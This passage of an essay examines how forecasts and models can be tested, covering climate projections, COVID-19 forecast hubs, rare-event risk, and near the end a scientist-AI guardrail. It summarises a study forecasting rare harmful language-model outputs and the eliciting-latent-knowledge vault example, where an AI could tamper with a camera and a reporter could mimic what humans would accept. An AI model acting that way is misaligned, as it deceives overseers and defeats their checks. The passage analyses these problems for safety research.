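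Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, four were too warm and three too cool. To correct for wrong assumptions about emissions, they then compared the warming per unit of forcing, expressed as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

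3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

For instance, a model might project 0.9 degrees of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5, while the world warms by 0.6 degrees after an increase of 1.0. The projection is 50% too warm, but warming per unit of forcing is the same in both cases, equivalent to 2.2 degrees per doubling of CO2, so the model's response to forcing is correct. After adjusting for differences in forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

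The table shows skill scores for a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell and for the three scenarios that James Hansen and colleagues ran on one model in 1988. A score of 1 is perfect, and a forecast of no warming would score 0.

| Projection | Assumed forcing | Skill on warming | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Scenario A | Grew 97% faster than the real forcing | 0.38 | 0.81 |
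| Hansen, Scenario B | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, Scenario C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell | Left out everything except carbon dioxide | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Scenario B, which Hansen considered the most plausible, projected about 54% too much warming. Adjusting for forcing by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. This correction fails for Scenario C because it assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, but the oceans keep warming for years after the forcing levels off. As a result, the same model scores poorly.

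Mitchell's projection was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled. It ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong, and it left out other gases, which made the forcing too weak. Hausfather and colleagues found the same pattern in several other projections from the 1970s. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, including one of the study's authors, concludes that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The corrected results support this better than the uncorrected ones, because a bad guess about emissions can't offset a bad response in the corrected test.

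The "14 of 17" result is still narrower evidence than it seems. The projections all concern global average surface temperature over overlapping periods, so they are far from 17 independent tests. The comparison also covers only the projected trends, not any stated probabilities. Because the world warmed by a little less than one degree over the whole period, the comparison provides less evidence about what happens at four degrees of warming.

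### Ancient climates

Modellers can test a climate model against larger changes from the distant past. At the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the air held roughly a third less carbon dioxide than before the Industrial Revolution. Evidence from shells, ice and other remains suggests the world was 5 to 7 degrees colder. Modellers can give a model the carbon dioxide levels and ice sheets of that time and compare the climate it simulates with this evidence.

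In 2021, Jiang Zhu, Bette Otto-Bliesner and colleagues simulated the last ice age with CESM2, a leading American climate model. The simulated climate cooled by more than 11 degrees. CESM2 had reproduced twentieth-century warming fairly well, so the ice age simulation exposed a fault that comparison with the modern record had not. The researchers traced the fault largely to how the model represented clouds.

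Tests against past climates are uncertain partly because researchers must infer the temperatures from chemical and biological traces, using further models. A model that simulates ice-age cooling correctly may still respond wrongly to warming, because the two involve different kinds of cloud and ice.

### Using one model to test predictions of another

Climate scientists also use recent observations to narrow the range of projected warming. Suppose each of 30 models simulates about three times as much future warming as past warming. If the real world has warmed by 1.1 degrees, this relation implies about 3.3 degrees more. Researchers call such a relation an emergent constraint.

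Researchers test the method without waiting until 2100 by removing one climate model and treating its simulated past as the real record. They fit the relation between past and future to the other models, use it to predict the removed model's future, and compare the prediction with that model's own simulation. They repeat this for every model and count how often the method's 90% intervals contain the simulated outcome. This resembles simulation-based calibration, but uses existing models instead of worlds drawn from a prior.

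A method that passes would probably work on an Earth that behaved like one of the models. But if every model omits the same process, the method can pass every test and still be wrong about the real Earth. Researchers also have to leave out close relatives of the removed model, since a near-copy would make its future too easy to predict.

New generations of models provide a harder test. In 2020, Manuel Schlund and colleagues checked 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the relations behind them were weaker in the newer models than in the previous generation. Some may have arisen by chance. If researchers search 1,000 unrelated variables across 15 independent models, about 18 will have a correlation of at least 0.6 with future warming by chance. With 30 independent models, the expected number is less than one.

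A constraint on snow has lasted much better. In 2006, Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that models with more darkening of land as snow melts each spring also have more darkening from snow loss over a century of warming. The relation persisted in later generations of models. The same physical process operates on both timescales, so there is a reason for the correlation.

### Related models and models that ran too hot

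A set of 30 climate models rarely amounts to 30 independent ones, because modelling centres share code, hire one another's staff and read the same papers. In 2013, Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman built a family tree of climate models based on how similar their results were, and models that shared code clustered together. Averaging all the models equally therefore gives extra weight to the largest family.

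If 10% of climate models project more than five degrees of warming, that doesn't mean the probability of such warming is 10%. Nobody designed the set of models to cover the possibilities. Modelling centres contribute whatever model they have, and they may adjust one that looks extreme before publishing its results. A weather ensemble, by contrast, is designed to represent the uncertainty in a forecast, and forecasters can check its spread against daily outcomes.

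The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, faced this problem in its 2021 report. The newest models had climate sensitivities between 1.8 and 5.6 degrees, and some of the highest were hard to reconcile with past warming. The IPCC judged that the real value was likely between 2.5 and 4 degrees, based on studies of individual processes, the modern record and ancient climates. To estimate future warming, it combined this judgement with observational constraints instead of averaging the models.

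*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out that climate scientists gave less weight to some models that warm too quickly, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Such a model might still accurately simulate how rainfall changes once the world is two degrees warmer.

### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemic modellers can check their forecasts against outcomes within weeks. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams each week and combined them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. It used the weighted interval score, which is close to the CRPS used in weather forecasting.

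The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths with a margin of uncertainty. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with less than 35% for some individual models. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, though it gave the single best forecast less often than any other model.

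Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, although coverage changed little for most models. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were about three to four times those at one week. The largest part of this increase came from outcomes higher than the forecasts, so the models had underestimated the chance of a new wave.

The models also tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring models only at turning points would reward a model that predicts a surge every week. Testing a predictor only on disasters that happened creates the same problem.

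COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths, because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, while next month's cases depend on infections that haven't happened yet. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that 95% prediction intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, and the last set had the worst scores.

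Influenza forecasts have had similar problems. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues reported in 2024 that the combined forecast of hospital admissions ranked second among the models in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. Its coverage was lower for forecasts further ahead, and it performed poorly when admissions changed quickly. AI may improve epidemic models. In 2025, Google researchers described a system that writes and tests scientific software, and 14 of its models outperformed the official ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. That comparison used past data, so it doesn't show how the models would perform if a new variant emerged.

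### Epidemic scenarios

A related project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams what would happen over the next 3 to 12 months under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a variant spreads. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) covers 14 rounds of these projections. The real value fell between the two assumed levels for 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check. But unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in half the rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

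The evaluators tried to separate errors in the scenarios from errors in the models. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant, then kept only the scenarios closest to reality, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. On these, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for a typical individual model. The ensemble's score for deaths was 58% better than a no-change forecast's, but the ensemble correctly identified only 24% of increases in cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

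A correct scenario didn't always produce an accurate projection. The assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right, but the models missed the timing and size of its wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low. Projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, helped by early data from South Africa and fairly stable behaviour.

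Choosing the closest scenarios afterwards also gives projections an advantage over ordinary forecasts, which have only one version. The evaluators suggest rerunning each model with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred, which would be a cleaner test. Even this wouldn't test the comparison that officials often need. To decide whether to recommend a booster, for example, they need to compare infections with and without it, but only one of those situations will occur.

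### Can anyone validate such a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, or show that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Natural systems are open. For example, a model of groundwater flow needs values for the rock's properties at every point, but geologists can measure only a few points, often at a much smaller scale than the model uses.

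When such a model fails, its users may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. A model's success is also hard to interpret, because a different model might have fitted just as well, or errors might have cancelled, as in Mitchell's projection. Modellers often adjust a model until it fits, then adjust it again when new data arrive. An error too small to notice over 20 years of records can become large over the thousands of years for which a nuclear waste site must be safe. Oreskes and colleagues accept that many varied successes make a model more likely to be correct, but deny that they can guarantee its future performance.

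Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, replies that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is true. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they have deliberately simplified it. A model is adequate if people who use it in a specified way, in specified circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. Parker's example is a storm surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether water will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours. A claim that this model is adequate covers those forecasters and their method in a climate like today's, but not the model's use in a much warmer climate.

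This makes the question more manageable and explains why the IPCC could reject a model for one variable and keep it for another. It also means a predictor's good record on examination questions may be irrelevant to its use in a guardrail. But the difficulty that Oreskes and colleagues raised remains. Forecasters can count how often the surge model succeeds under familiar conditions, but to rely on it in conditions that haven't occurred, they need a reason to expect that whatever made it succeed before will still operate.

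### When mechanisms carry over

Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 new infections this week, twice as many as last week. If infections keep doubling, the town will have 128,000 new infections in a single week seven weeks from now, which is more than its population. A model that includes immunity after infection avoids this error. Its builders can include immunity even if they have never observed a large outbreak, because they know about it from other evidence. They have no comparable basis for predicting when frightened people will start staying at home.

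Climate models combine established physics with approximations. Physicists have measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and energy is conserved in any climate. But clouds are too small for global models to simulate directly, so modellers approximate them, which causes much of the disagreement about climate sensitivity. Predicting an unobserved climate from weather records alone is riskier still. In 2024, NeuralGCM's developers reported that even their model, which combines equations of atmospheric physics with a neural network, didn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

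The requirement by Bengio and colleagues that future events share mechanisms with past ones is a formal version of this continuity. Let f_y be the rule that determines a variable y from its causes. For every future variable y, there must be a past variable y′ with

f_y = f_y′.

The Predictor may be uncertain which rule is correct, but what it learns about the rule from the past also applies to the future. Bengio and colleagues justify this by assuming that causal laws don't change over time. Even the first explosion at a new kind of chemical plant could meet the requirement if the leak, the spark and the reaction each appear separately in the records.

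The requirement is less plausible for the rules that a predictor with limited computation would have to use. When Omicron appeared, the rule relating vaccination to infection changed, even though the laws of chemistry didn't. Predicting that change from chemistry would have required working out how a virus nobody had yet seen would interact with millions of immune systems. New institutions and technologies can change rules about human behaviour in the same way.

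The requirement can also hold without helping much. The paper counts as "past" any variable that could have influenced the records, even if nobody observed it, so the records may contain little information about the shared rule. The records may also cover only part of the rule's range. Suppose a reactor has always run below 70 degrees, and two rules could describe its heat output. Under the first, heat output doubles with every 10-degree rise. The second is identical up to 80 degrees, where a second reaction starts and the temperature runs out of control. The true rule governs both past and future, so the requirement holds. But both rules fit the records equally well, so the Predictor's probability of a runaway at 90 degrees comes entirely from its prior.

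Heating a few grams of the mixture to 90 degrees in a laboratory could show whether the second reaction exists. To predict what happens in the reactor, the chemists would also need to test their model of heat loss, because a large vessel loses heat more slowly than a test tube.

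## Can the probability of a rare or unprecedented event be tested?

Chemists can heat a few grams of a mixture to 90 degrees, but nobody can run thousands of full-size reactors to count how many explode. If a predictor gives an explosion a one-in-a-million chance per year, evaluators can usually compare that probability only with a record of years without an explosion.

### What a clean record shows

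Suppose reactors of one design have run for n reactor-years without an explosion, and each reactor-year carries the same independent probability p of one. The chance of no explosions in that time is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. A thousand reactor-years without an explosion therefore put a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the annual risk per reactor. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about three million reactor-years without an explosion.

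Choosing between two forecasts is no easier. Each year without an explosion favours an annual probability of one in a million over one in a thousand by a factor of 1.001, so it takes about 3,000 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. Favouring one in ten million over one in a million by 20 to 1 takes about 3.3 million. A single explosion favours one in a thousand over one in a million by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the evidence from almost 7,000 years without one.

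Proper scores can't get around this. Suppose the true risk is one in a thousand, and evaluators add up the penalties over 1,000 reactor-years.

| Explosions | Score | Penalty for forecasting 1 in 1,000 | Penalty for forecasting 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brier | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| None | Logarithmic | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| One | Brier | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| One | Logarithmic | 7.9 | 13.8 |

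Suppose 1,000 reactors each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding. One forecast gives that probability for each reactor, and another gives 1 in a million. There is a 37% chance that no reactor explodes, in which case the second forecast gets the better score even though it is wrong by a factor of 1,000. If one reactor explodes, the first forecast scores better, but the total Brier penalties differ by only 0.001, so ordinary variation on other questions would hide the difference. The total logarithmic penalties differ by 5.9, but that difference depends almost entirely on one event, and two evaluators who disagree about whether it counts as an explosion would rank the forecasts in opposite orders.

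### Scoring only the disasters

If evaluators score only the cases where a disaster happened, a forecaster can do best by always giving disaster a probability of 100%, because false alarms aren't counted. Evaluators may still be drawn to this method because the disasters carry most of the information. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how public debate creates the same incentive. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

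Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome, while the unconditional forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives each forecaster's CRPS, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
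|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best when only the largest outcomes are evaluated. The last column shows a remedy, the threshold-weighted CRPS. It includes only thresholds above a chosen level but still evaluates every case, so false alarms greatly worsen the extremist's score.

Calibrated forecasters also look worse than they are when evaluators choose which cases to score by their outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. On most such days, demand exceeded the forecast, so a calibrated forecaster judged only on those days will seem to have underestimated demand.

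Weighted scores remove the reward for exaggeration, but in most of Lerch and colleagues' tests they were no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at detecting a wrong forecast. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this result. It shows that the most powerful test for choosing between two fully specified distributions compares the probability each gave to all the data, which amounts to comparing their total logarithmic scores.

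The choice of score has also shaped a dispute about AI weather models. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally came first when they scored only the records that occurred. It did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times when they used a weighted squared error that includes false alarms. It had predicted 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted only 0.38 times as many heat records as occurred and missed 73% of the real ones, while the physics-based model missed 47%.

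The weighted squared error also treats the two kinds of mistake unequally. It can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which is the wrong weighting if missing a disaster does more harm than a false alarm.

### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two checks on outcomes above a high threshold. The first divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If a predictor's probabilities of a leak above 100 kilograms add up to 20 across many plants, and 30 such leaks occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the predictor underestimates how often they occur. A predictor that greatly overestimates how often they occur would have a ratio far below 1. The second check tests whether the predictor forecasts the severity of these outcomes correctly, because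 it might get the number of large leaks right but expect them to average 120 kilograms when they average 500.

Forecasts can pass the usual calibration checks and still fail these two. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied both to forecasts of record heat in 2022. The ratio was 1.48 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and about 0.97 for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Developers can also train for tail calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for miscalibrated tails to the training loss.

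Both checks need outcomes above the threshold, so evaluators have to set it low enough that some outcomes exceed it. Further into the tail, even a proper score stops being useful. Allen and colleagues cite a proof from *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail.

A large error in the tail of a forecast can have almost no effect on its score. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of a loss above 30 is about one in ten trillion. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9999% and the remaining one in a million to a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x). The forecast probability of a loss above 30 is then about 340,000 times too high, but the expected logarithmic score is worse than the true distribution's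 by at most 0.000001.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the chance of something larger than anything on record. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold t approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > t + x | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive, very large outcomes remain fairly likely. When it is zero, their probability falls exponentially with their size, and when it is negative, outcomes have a maximum.

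Suppose a river has risen above 3 metres fifty times, and σ is 1 metre. If ξ is 0, the chance that the next such flood will exceed 9 metres is about one in 400. If ξ is 0.2, the chance is about one in 50, and if ξ is −0.2, a flood that high is impossible. With fifty floods, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so we can't reliably distinguish these cases from the records.

Data on more floods would help only if the largest floods continue the pattern of the smaller ones. The theory assumes that the shape of the tail settles as the threshold rises, and that past floods are large enough to show that shape. If the worst flood came from a dam bursting upstream, a curve fitted to the other fifty would give no information about it, because that mechanism played no part in them.

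In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the theory to predict when a language model would give dangerous chemical or biological instructions. A request that fails in a hundred attempts may still succeed once in 10,000, so they measured each request's probability of success, not just whether it succeeded. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They took the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 requests and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least that high. They then extended the line to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

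The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values. Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk, which can be high even when each request is unlikely to succeed. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one will succeed is 63%.

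These are good results for such small samples, but the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. The later requests also came from the same source as the earlier ones, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues could measure a small probability by running the model as often as they liked, but nobody can rerun a chemical plant's history to see how often it would have exploded.

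### Storms stronger than any in training

A neural network doesn't fit a tail explicitly, so evaluators have to test by experiment whether it can extrapolate. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of the AI weather model FourCastNet on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. The first version was complete. The second left out every period with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5, which removed a quarter of the data. The third left out the same amount at random but kept the strong storms. The last two each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin.

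They tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined by a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Copies trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980. When a forecast started from a storm that was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. Removing the same amount of data at random did little harm. All three kinds of copy were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so an average score would not have shown the problem.

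Copies of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones in the western Pacific did much better there than copies trained without strong tropical cyclones anywhere. The training data included plenty of storms from outside the tropics, which often have equally low pressures, but different physics drives those storms and they didn't help. FourCastNet apparently needed examples of the same mechanism at a similar strength, but they didn't have to come from the same place.

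This also limits what Wessel and colleagues' results show, because their records were the highest temperatures for a particular place, month and hour, and a model may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. Newer models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave better location probabilities than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors. Its training data included strong cyclones, so this study doesn't repeat Sun and colleagues' test.

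### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

For complex machines, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the chains of failures that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the results. In 1975, a study led by Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the risk of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Rasmussen's estimate implies an expected 0.7 accidents and only a 4% chance of three or more, so it was probably too low for the world as a whole. But the study covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. American reactors had one such accident in roughly 3,600 reactor-years. Under the estimate, the chance of at least one was about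 16%, so the American record alone doesn't refute it. Fukushima counts as one accident here because a single tsunami caused all three of its meltdowns, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

The Space Shuttle is a clearer case. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

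NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost the vehicle in two of them. The probability of two or more losses is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, as management claimed. The 24 successful flights before Challenger had favoured management's figure, but only by a factor of 1.3. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers had no large trials to rely on either. Their better estimate must therefore have come from something other than accident statistics.

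Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used thirty years of experience to recalculate the risk at earlier stages of the programme. They estimated it at roughly 1 in 10 for early missions and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* reports that new rockets in general have failed much more often in early flights than risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually describe a rocket after testing and use have exposed many of its faults.

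### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when it is, then the chance of both is one in a million. This makes the total probability of catastrophe about a thousand times the report's figure.

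The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

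Ord and colleagues also examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. One influential analysis put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only observe a planet that had survived, however high the risk was. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

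Some people object that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Others object that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. The argument could be flawed, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

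I think these replies succeed, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |

The second row might apply if there were other good reasons to expect safety. The third might apply if two independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The physicists who made the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider also combined several arguments. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that black holes which didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed certain stars. *Judicial Review of Uncertain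 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even three strong arguments can't support a figure that small, because they might share a mistake.

A Bayesian predictor averages over many theories, but its estimate can't include the chance that its calculation is wrong or that it has missed a theory. Adding the same correction to every estimate wouldn't help the scientist AI's guardrail. Suppose releasing an answer raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds. Adding one in a million to both estimates shrinks that rise to 0.009. Evaluators would need to know how likely a mistake is to make the predictor miss a danger that comes specifically from releasing the answer.

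### Checking something closer to hand

Ord and colleagues recommend testing whether a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters correctly. Evaluators could test an estimate for a reactor explosion by starting with the steps that lead to one. Suppose a predictor estimates a one in 100 annual chance of a leak, a one in 100 chance that the alarm then fails, and a one in 100 chance that the leak ignites. Multiplying these gives a one in a million annual chance of an explosion. A few thousand reactor-years would provide dozens of leaks, and engineers could test the alarm separately.

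But multiplying assumes the failures are independent. If 1% of leaks happen during a power surge that both disables the alarm and causes a spark, the risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the multiplied estimate. Separate tests of the alarm and the wiring could easily miss this shared cause.

Near misses can reveal connections between failures, because several things go wrong together. They can also create false confidence. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found damaged seals after several flights, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. To estimate the risk of a disaster from near misses, evaluators must know how often a near miss turns into one, which is hard to measure when no disaster has happened.

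Simulations can produce near misses that are absent from the historical record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, Fiona turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. This suggests that such a storm is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because an algorithm searched for the changes that would produce it. The result also depends on the weather model being right about a storm that nobody has observed.

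Another approach is to estimate the probability from how often the event happened in similar cases, known as a reference class. Cross and Vesely estimate a new rocket's risk from the first flights of earlier rockets, which avoids assuming that the new rocket is already mature. This works well when there are many similar cases, but when there are few, the choice of class can determine the estimate. A technology unlike any before it may have no useful reference class.

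Finally, evaluators can pool forecasts of many rare events whose outcomes they will soon learn. A general predictor could answer millions of questions, so evaluators might collect three million events that it gives a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If the predictor is well calibrated, about three of them should happen. If thirty do, it is clearly overconfident. But the total could look right even if the predictor is badly wrong about a small group of questions. If 300 of the three million events are catastrophes with a true risk of one in 1,000 each, there is a 74% chance that none of the catastrophes will happen during the test.

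## Does calibration on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Pooling millions of forecasts of rare events helps only if evaluators eventually learn which events happened. For some questions they never learn the answer, because they can't observe what a person intended or what would have followed from an action nobody took, and a hidden cause may leave no trace they can recognise. The scientist AI's guardrail depends on questions like these. To estimate the harm from releasing an answer, it has to estimate what the user intends to do with it, and if the answer is withheld, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been released.

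Good scores on checkable questions don't show how a predictor will answer uncheckable ones, because two predictors can agree on every checkable question and still differ on all the others. For example, one might report what the data support, while the other reports what a human judge would accept. The two give the same answer whenever the judge is right, so correct answers to checkable questions can't show which kind of predictor gave them, however many there are.

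### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary vault. An AI system controls the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

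To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally. People could add a "reporter", a part that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. The table shows two reporters that this training could produce.

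| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera, then takes it | Black screen | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless false picture | Diamond | Yes or no, as the system's internal calculations imply: no | Yes |

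The direct translator converts the system's internal representation into human terms. For example, if the system represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that the diamond is in the thief's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Training can't include the last row, because people would label it wrongly. On the other rows the two reporters make identical errors, so the training data don't favor either. If people make even one predictable mistake in their labels, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake.

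### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time can make an honest but wrong call by relying on them. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore rewards honesty on the training questions, and the theorem concerns the system's answers to other questions.

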